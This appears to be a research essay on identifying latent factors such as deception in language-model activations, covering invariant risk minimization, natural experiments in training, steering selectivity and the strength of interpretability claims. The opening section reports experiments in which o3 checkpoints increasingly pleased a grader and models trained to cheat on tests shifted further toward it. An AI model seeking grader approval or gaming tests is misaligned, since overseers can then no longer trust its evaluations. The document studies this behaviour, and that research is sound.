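The late checkpoint followed the grader's supposed preference much more closely than the early one. Both sets of documents discuss honesty, so reading about it can't explain the difference between the copies. Reading about honesty may still have made both copies break fewer promises, since both copies of the early checkpoint broke far fewer than the same model had before reading any documents.

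On harmless matters of coding style, such as whether to use double quotes, the o3 checkpoints also increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, averaged over 14 coding evaluations. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over the same run. This suggests that the training made the models more sensitive to graders in particular, not to instructions or documents in general.

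The method also responded to a known change in training. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, and 86 points in versions of the model that other people had trained to cheat on tests.

This resembles the experiments that Kenton and colleagues describe, because it changes what the model believes an action achieves and tests whether the model adapts. It doesn't show whether the model wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its weights. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. As in the test with the mouse, researchers could try to separate them by convincing the model that the grader's verdict no longer has consequences and seeing whether it still tries to please the grader, though the model might not believe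 this.

The results also apply only to the kinds of task tested. A model's concept of its grader might affect its behavior when it writes code, where the tasks resemble its training, but not in ordinary conversation.

### Does the shift leave the goal alone?

Two environments identify a reward only if the agent has the same reward in both. A new context can satisfy this condition because the model's weights don't change. If we tell a model that cheating will no longer improve its score, its goal may stay the same while its best course of action changes, and its response then reveals the goal. But many system prompts assign a goal, for example by telling the model to sell a product. If we compared the model's behavior under such a prompt with its behavior when told to give impartial advice, we would probably learn how well it follows instructions. Useful contexts change the consequences of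 the model's actions without telling it what to want. The model also mustn't mistake the change for a test.

Ordinary fine-tuning is more likely to break the condition that the model's goal stays the same. If a run replaces one goal with another, no single reward explains the model's behaviour both before and after it, and a method that assumes one may return a blend or find no solution. The log-ratio still describes what the run rewarded, but not the model's earlier goal. Højmark and colleagues also fine-tuned their models, but with documents intended to change beliefs and leave goals alone. Their conclusions depend on the documents having had roughly that effect.

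We can use changes of both environment and training if we keep them separate. Within each checkpoint, we would vary the consequences of the model's actions to find out what it pursues, and then compare the results between checkpoints. The experiment with o3 follows this pattern. Because it measures only behaviour, the early and late checkpoints don't need to share a goal or an encoding.

Finding the goal in the activations is harder. If a model has the same goal in every context, the corresponding latent factor is constant and adds the same vector to the activations for every text. None of the variation in the activations comes from the goal, so contexts alone can't identify its direction. Comparing contexts would mostly reveal the beliefs and plans through which the goal affects behaviour. We would also need checkpoints with different goals, but the training that changed the goal may also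 have changed how the model encodes it.

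## Are the available shifts varied enough, and how can a result be tested?

Even if fine-tuning did not change a model's encoding, a developer would have only a few training stages to compare. The stages also differ in many ways at once, and nobody chose those differences at random.

### When there are too few environments

Invariant risk minimization looks for a representation for which the same predictor is best in every environment. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied data in which some features have the same relationship to the label in every environment, while other, misleading features have a relationship that varies. They proved that when the encoding is linear, the method finds the right predictor only if there are more environments than misleading features.

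Suppose we want to predict whether an answer is deceptive (y = 1) or honest (y = −1), and the two are equally common. Two misleading features, length and hedging, each have independent noise of variance 1. The table shows their averages in three environments.

| Environment | Length | Hedging | Length + hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2y | y | 3y |
| B | y | 2y | 3y |
| C | 2y | 2y | 4y |

With only A and B, the log-odds that an answer is deceptive are 3 times the sum of length and hedging in both environments. The sum therefore satisfies the invariance constraint and lowers the training error, so the method will use it. In a new environment where deceptive answers were shorter and less hedged than honest ones, the sum would favor the wrong label. Adding C rules out the sum, because the log-odds there are 4 times the sum, and no other weighted sum of the two features satisfies the constraint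 in all three environments. An environment where both features averaged 1.5y would not have helped, because the sum would again average 3y.

With a nonlinear encoding, having many training environments isn't enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the right predictor on almost all the training data but relies on the misleading features in any environment that differs enough from the training ones. The penalty used in practice is close to zero for this predictor. To exclude such predictors, the training environments would have to cover nearly the whole range of possible environments, and then ordinary training should work about as well.

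Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical version of the method can do worse than ordinary training. This version requires only that rescaling the prediction can't reduce the error in any training environment. In their example, a reliable clue matches the label 90% of the time in every environment, while a misleading clue matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. In another environment, where the misleading clue matched the label only 10% of the time, the average loss was 0.18 for the truly invariant predictor, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the practical version.

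The practical version's predictions were slightly too confident when the two clues agreed and not confident enough when they disagreed. These errors cancelled out in both training environments, so rescaling couldn't improve the predictions. Adding any number of environments in which the misleading clue was right more than 72% of the time would have led to the same predictor. (When the researchers trained neural networks on a version of this problem with coloured digits, the practical version did about as badly as ordinary training, not worse.)

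### Few stages, many factors

A typical developer could compare a base model with checkpoints saved after supervised fine-tuning, preference-based training and reinforcement learning. In the exponential-tilt example, these four models give at most three weighted sums of the factors. Wang and colleagues' dictionary for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features, and even if most of those are redundant, the model surely has far more than three factors. Saving more checkpoints within a stage helps only if the factors change at different times, as the coding task and misalignment did in Schreiber and Goldstein's runs.

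Recovering one chosen factor takes much less variety. Suppose one fine-tuning run shifts deception along with a thousand other factors, and a control run shifts the other thousand by the same amounts but leaves deception alone. Subtracting the control's log-density ratio from the first run's leaves only deception's contribution. Three environments (the original model and the two runs) are then enough, however many factors the model has. But such a control is hard to find. Dubiński and colleagues found that training on insecure code requested for teaching, which had looked like a good control for emergent misalignment, also caused some misalignment.

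We could also use environments that leave deception unchanged while other factors vary. Under the theorem of Yao and colleagues, a suitable pair of environments identifies the unchanged factors as a block. If each pair left deception and a random half of 1,000 other factors unchanged, about one other factor would share every block with deception after ten pairs (1,000/2¹⁰ ≈ 1). Real shifts won't divide the factors so neatly, and we would need to know that deception stayed the same in each pair.

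### Why the origin of a shift matters

A single stage of preference-based training may make a model more polite, more cautious and better informed about its developer's policies. The next stage starts from the resulting model, so its effect may depend on the earlier training. Developers also choose data after seeing how the last checkpoint behaved. If they give extra honesty training to the models that lie most, honesty training will tend to be correlated with dishonesty, just as hospital treatment is correlated with illness.

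*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in comparisons of existing models. Newer model families need much less computing power to reach a given benchmark score. Better architectures could explain this, but developers have also increasingly chosen training data that resemble the benchmarks. To credit the architecture, we would have to assume exchangeability, meaning that models with the new architecture would on average have scored the same as the others if they had used the old one. We can't test this assumption from the observed models alone.

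The identification theorems require some factors to stay the same or to vary independently. They don't require environments to be assigned at random, but random assignment is the usual reason for believing that the requirement is met. In a natural experiment, circumstances assign the treatment in a way that is as good as random. The roadworks outside the café would qualify if the council chose the month without regard to anything that affects drink sales, but not if it always dug in cold weeks because fewer people were out.

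### Natural experiments inside a training run

Shuffled training data provide variation of this kind. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) used it to estimate how much training on a text improves a model's later predictions of that text. We can't observe how well the same model would have predicted the text without training on it. But the developers of Pythia, a family of open models, shuffled their training texts and kept some others for validation, so chance largely determined when the model saw each training text.

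Let Ȳ_c(g) be the average log-likelihood that checkpoint c gives to the texts from training step g, and let Ȳ_c(∞) be the average for validation texts, which the model never trains on. The difference-in-differences estimate of memorisation is

[Ȳ_c(g) − Ȳ_{g−1}(g)] − [Ȳ_c(∞) − Ȳ_{g−1}(∞)].

If the average rises by 50 for the trained texts and by 30 for the validation texts, the estimate is 20. This assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have improved equally if the model had trained on neither. It also assumes that a text has no effect before the model trains on it. Shuffling makes parallel trends plausible, and they can hold even if the groups start at different levels, perhaps because the developers removed duplicates from only one.

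Lesci and colleagues applied the method to about 14,300 training texts and 2,000 validation texts. Larger models memorised more and for longer, while the smallest, with 70 million parameters, showed no lasting memorisation. At the end of the first pass through the data, memorisation was strongest for the texts used most recently in training.

We can't easily apply this design to whole training stages. Lesci and colleagues had thousands of texts to compare, but a fine-tuning stage happens once to a whole model, and we seldom have an otherwise identical copy that skipped it. König and colleagues also warn that training on one text can change how well the model predicts another, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. This interference is a nuisance in a study of memorisation, but in a study of deception, the spread from trained texts to other texts is what we want to measure,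 and subtracting the trend in the validation texts would remove it.

Other researchers have used different arbitrary features of training as natural experiments. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) uses the cutoff in a tokeniser's vocabulary. The tokeniser adds pieces of words in ranked order until the vocabulary reaches a fixed size. Pieces just inside the cutoff should resemble those just outside it, so a jump in the model's behaviour at the cutoff measures the effect of giving a piece its own token.

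Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used training order to test whether one model descends from another. A model tends to give higher probabilities to texts it saw later in training, so a descendant's probabilities should correlate with the order of texts in the original run. If that order was random, an unrelated model can show such a correlation only by chance, whatever the texts contain. The researchers can therefore calculate the exact probability that a correlation at least as strong as the one observed would arise by chance. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, and this probability was at most about one in 100 million for all but six.

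That guarantee applies only within a phase of training whose data the developers shuffled. They choose the order of the phases themselves, and this order also affects the model's activations. *Fresh in memory* (2025) reports that after six fine-tuning stages in sequence, a model's activations linearly encoded how recently it had learned something. If we compared material from early and late stages, we might find a direction for recency and mistake it for whatever else differed between the stages.

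Researchers can also plan the variation. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments in a single pretraining run, and repeated this with models of up to 2.7 billion parameters. The planted data included facts about fictional entities, maths problems and triggers for unwanted behaviour, and the experiments changed only 1.8% of the training data. They reproduced the results of five earlier studies. To check whether the experiments affected one another, they continued training existing checkpoints on the planted data, and found that any effects were negligible.

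Researchers could similarly choose at random which fine-tuning runs include examples of deception, a new writing style, or both. Interactions would be a bigger worry there, since a model is more likely to connect deception with style than to connect fictional facts with maths problems.

### Tests that could refute a result

We can first check how many independent directions the shifts cover. We build a matrix in which each row is the average change in activations from the baseline to one environment, then count the singular values that are larger than those from random splits of a single environment. If ten environments yield only three such values, then in the simplest case (Gaussian factors, a linear encoding and exponential tilts) we can recover at most a three-dimensional part of the factors.

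Small singular values are also a warning. If two contexts give us 2s + f and 2.1s + f, we can find sentiment by subtracting the first sum from the second and dividing by 0.1, but an error of 0.1 in either sum then becomes an error of 1 in sentiment. A high rank is weaker evidence than a low one, because a run that moved the concept directions would also raise the rank.

Testing a prediction in a held-out environment can reveal a false assumption. In the two-factor example, if a third environment gives different eigenvectors, the encoding may have changed, or the factors may have become correlated. A correct prediction is more convincing if the held-out environment differs in kind from the others. Kamath and colleagues prove that, without restrictions on how environments vary, a relation can hold in infinitely many of them and still fail in another. For emergent misalignment, we should hold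 out a run trained on data in another format, since the advice datasets are all conversational. If we have labels, we can also use the swap-cost test to check whether a direction is specific to its context.

A more direct test is to plant a factor by fine-tuning a model to have a known change, then see whether the method finds it without labels. If the method misses the planted factor, we shouldn't trust it to find unknown ones. Success is weaker evidence, since narrow fine-tuning tends to leave unusually clear traces. König and colleagues give a related example from privacy research. Fine-tuning experiments often repeat each text many times, whereas a model typically sees a pretraining text once and then forgets it, so these experiments overestimate how much private data a model leaks. A harder test would plant two weak factors that often occur together and mix their examples with ordinary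 data.

We can also repeat both the fine-tuning and the analysis with new random seeds. If repeated analyses of the same activations yield different factors, the activations don't determine a unique factor. Some disagreement between training runs is normal. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) found that changing only the initial weights or the order of the data made models' outputs distinguishable. The effect of a training stage should be larger than the disagreement between seeds. Even if all the runs agree, they may share a mistake, such as confusing deception with recency.

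Finally, we can intervene on the recovered factor. If a large change in it doesn't affect the relevant behaviour, the model probably doesn't use it, at least at that layer. If unrelated concepts also change, the direction may be a blend of several concepts. But we should expect some side effects. If an intent to deceive makes a model's answers more confident, steering along the correct direction for deception should also change their confidence.

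No combination of these tests can prove that we have found the right factor, because a rival set of coordinates passes them all if it makes the same predictions for every environment and intervention we try. We can rule out the remaining rivals only by relying on a theorem's assumptions. The tests can show that some of those assumptions are false, but not that all of them are true.

### Do features that look separate act separately?

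Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, using concepts they had labelled themselves. They generated about 382,000 sentences with known voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other), and controlled how often positive sentiment and the science domain occurred together. They then trained probes and several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

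Most of the autoencoders' features tracked only one concept, though it generally took about ten features to capture everything the autoencoders contained about a concept. Probes matched the true concepts best, at least until the correlation between sentiment and domain reached 0.9. Sparse shift autoencoders were among the best methods that don't use labels, and their scores stayed roughly level as the correlation rose.

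The researchers then steered the models with the feature that correlated best with each concept and used probes on the final layer to measure how much every concept changed. They calculated selectivity by dividing the change in the target concept by the total change in the others, ignoring signs. The table shows average selectivity at low (0.1) and high (0.9) correlation between sentiment and domain.

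| Sparse autoencoder | Pythia, low | Pythia, high | Gemma, low | Gemma, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ReLU) | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Top-K | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

All the averages are below 1, so the side effects together were typically larger than the intended effect. But each total covers several values of the other concepts, so a single side effect would usually be smaller than the intended one. Some features were much more selective than average, scoring up to 1.29 for sparse shift autoencoders. Selectivity was not consistently lower when the concepts were more correlated, so correlation in the training data doesn't seem to be the main cause of the side effects.

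Steering with two features at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects (R² of at least 0.98), so features can each affect several concepts without interacting. Yi and colleagues' theory predicts that the effects of two system prompts add up if the prompts act on separate mechanisms. Checking this prediction has limited value, because effects can also add up when each intervention affects several concepts. For example, the log-density ratios of two exponential tilts add up even if each tilt shifts every factor.

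The experiment used simple sentences and only four concepts. It also set each steered feature to five times its highest normal value, which may have produced unusual activations. It is therefore a poor guide to how often steering fails in practice, but it shows that a feature can correlate with only one concept and still change others when we steer with it.

### How strong a claim does the evidence support?

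In their position paper on causality, Joshi and colleagues recommend matching each claim about a model to one of three levels of evidence, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For deception, the claims might be:

- **Association.** A direction separates deceptive answers from honest ones.
- **Intervention.** Changing the activations along this direction changes how often the model deceives.
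- **Counterfactual.** The model would have answered a particular prompt honestly if its activation along this direction had been lower.

Evidence for one level doesn't establish the next. Even a theorem that uniquely identifies a factor shows only that the activations contain it. We need interventions to show that the model uses it.

Joshi and colleagues audited 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers, comparing the level of evidence each method provides with the level the wording suggested. Of the 185 claims they could score, 53.5% were worded so that readers could take them as stronger than the evidence. For example, a paper might change some of a model's activations, observe an effect on its behaviour, and report having found "the circuit" for that behaviour. The word "the" suggests that no other circuit could produce the same effect, which the experiment doesn't show.

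The audit is only a rough measure. Claude Opus 4.5 made the main annotations, and other language models that repeated them agreed only moderately. A fact-check against the original papers covered 43 of the claims. The researchers also counted "encodes" as a counterfactual claim, though many people use it to mean only that a probe can read the concept. When they excluded claims that seemed too strong only because of conventional wording, the share fell to 47%. They say the figure measures the risk of misreading and isn't evidence that the findings are wrong.

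### Is it enough that a method works?

Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs identifiability. Joshi and colleagues discuss a 2025 proposal by Nanda and colleagues to judge methods by how well they do on proxy tasks, chosen so that success on them would bring us closer to the real goal. Steering vectors can already make models refuse requests, although nobody has proved that the vectors are unique. CARE's shared direction also reduced the influence of context on probes for subject–verb agreement, even when the context labels were random.

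Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy supports a broader claim only if researchers can rule out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. Ruling these out is an identifiability problem. Joshi and colleagues point to sparse autoencoder probes that failed when the data changed, and argue that the theory can help researchers anticipate such failures by showing which assumptions to check.

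Their reply is convincing for deception, because most available proxies are lies that someone instructed a model to tell. If we had a trusted collection of unprompted lies, good results on it would be enough for many purposes, even if the detector had not found a unique factor. The pragmatists also have a point, since a theorem's guarantee holds only when its assumptions do, and fine-tuning probably violates some of them. For now, a probe that has passed many varied tests may deserve more trust than a factor recovered under assumptions nobody has checked.
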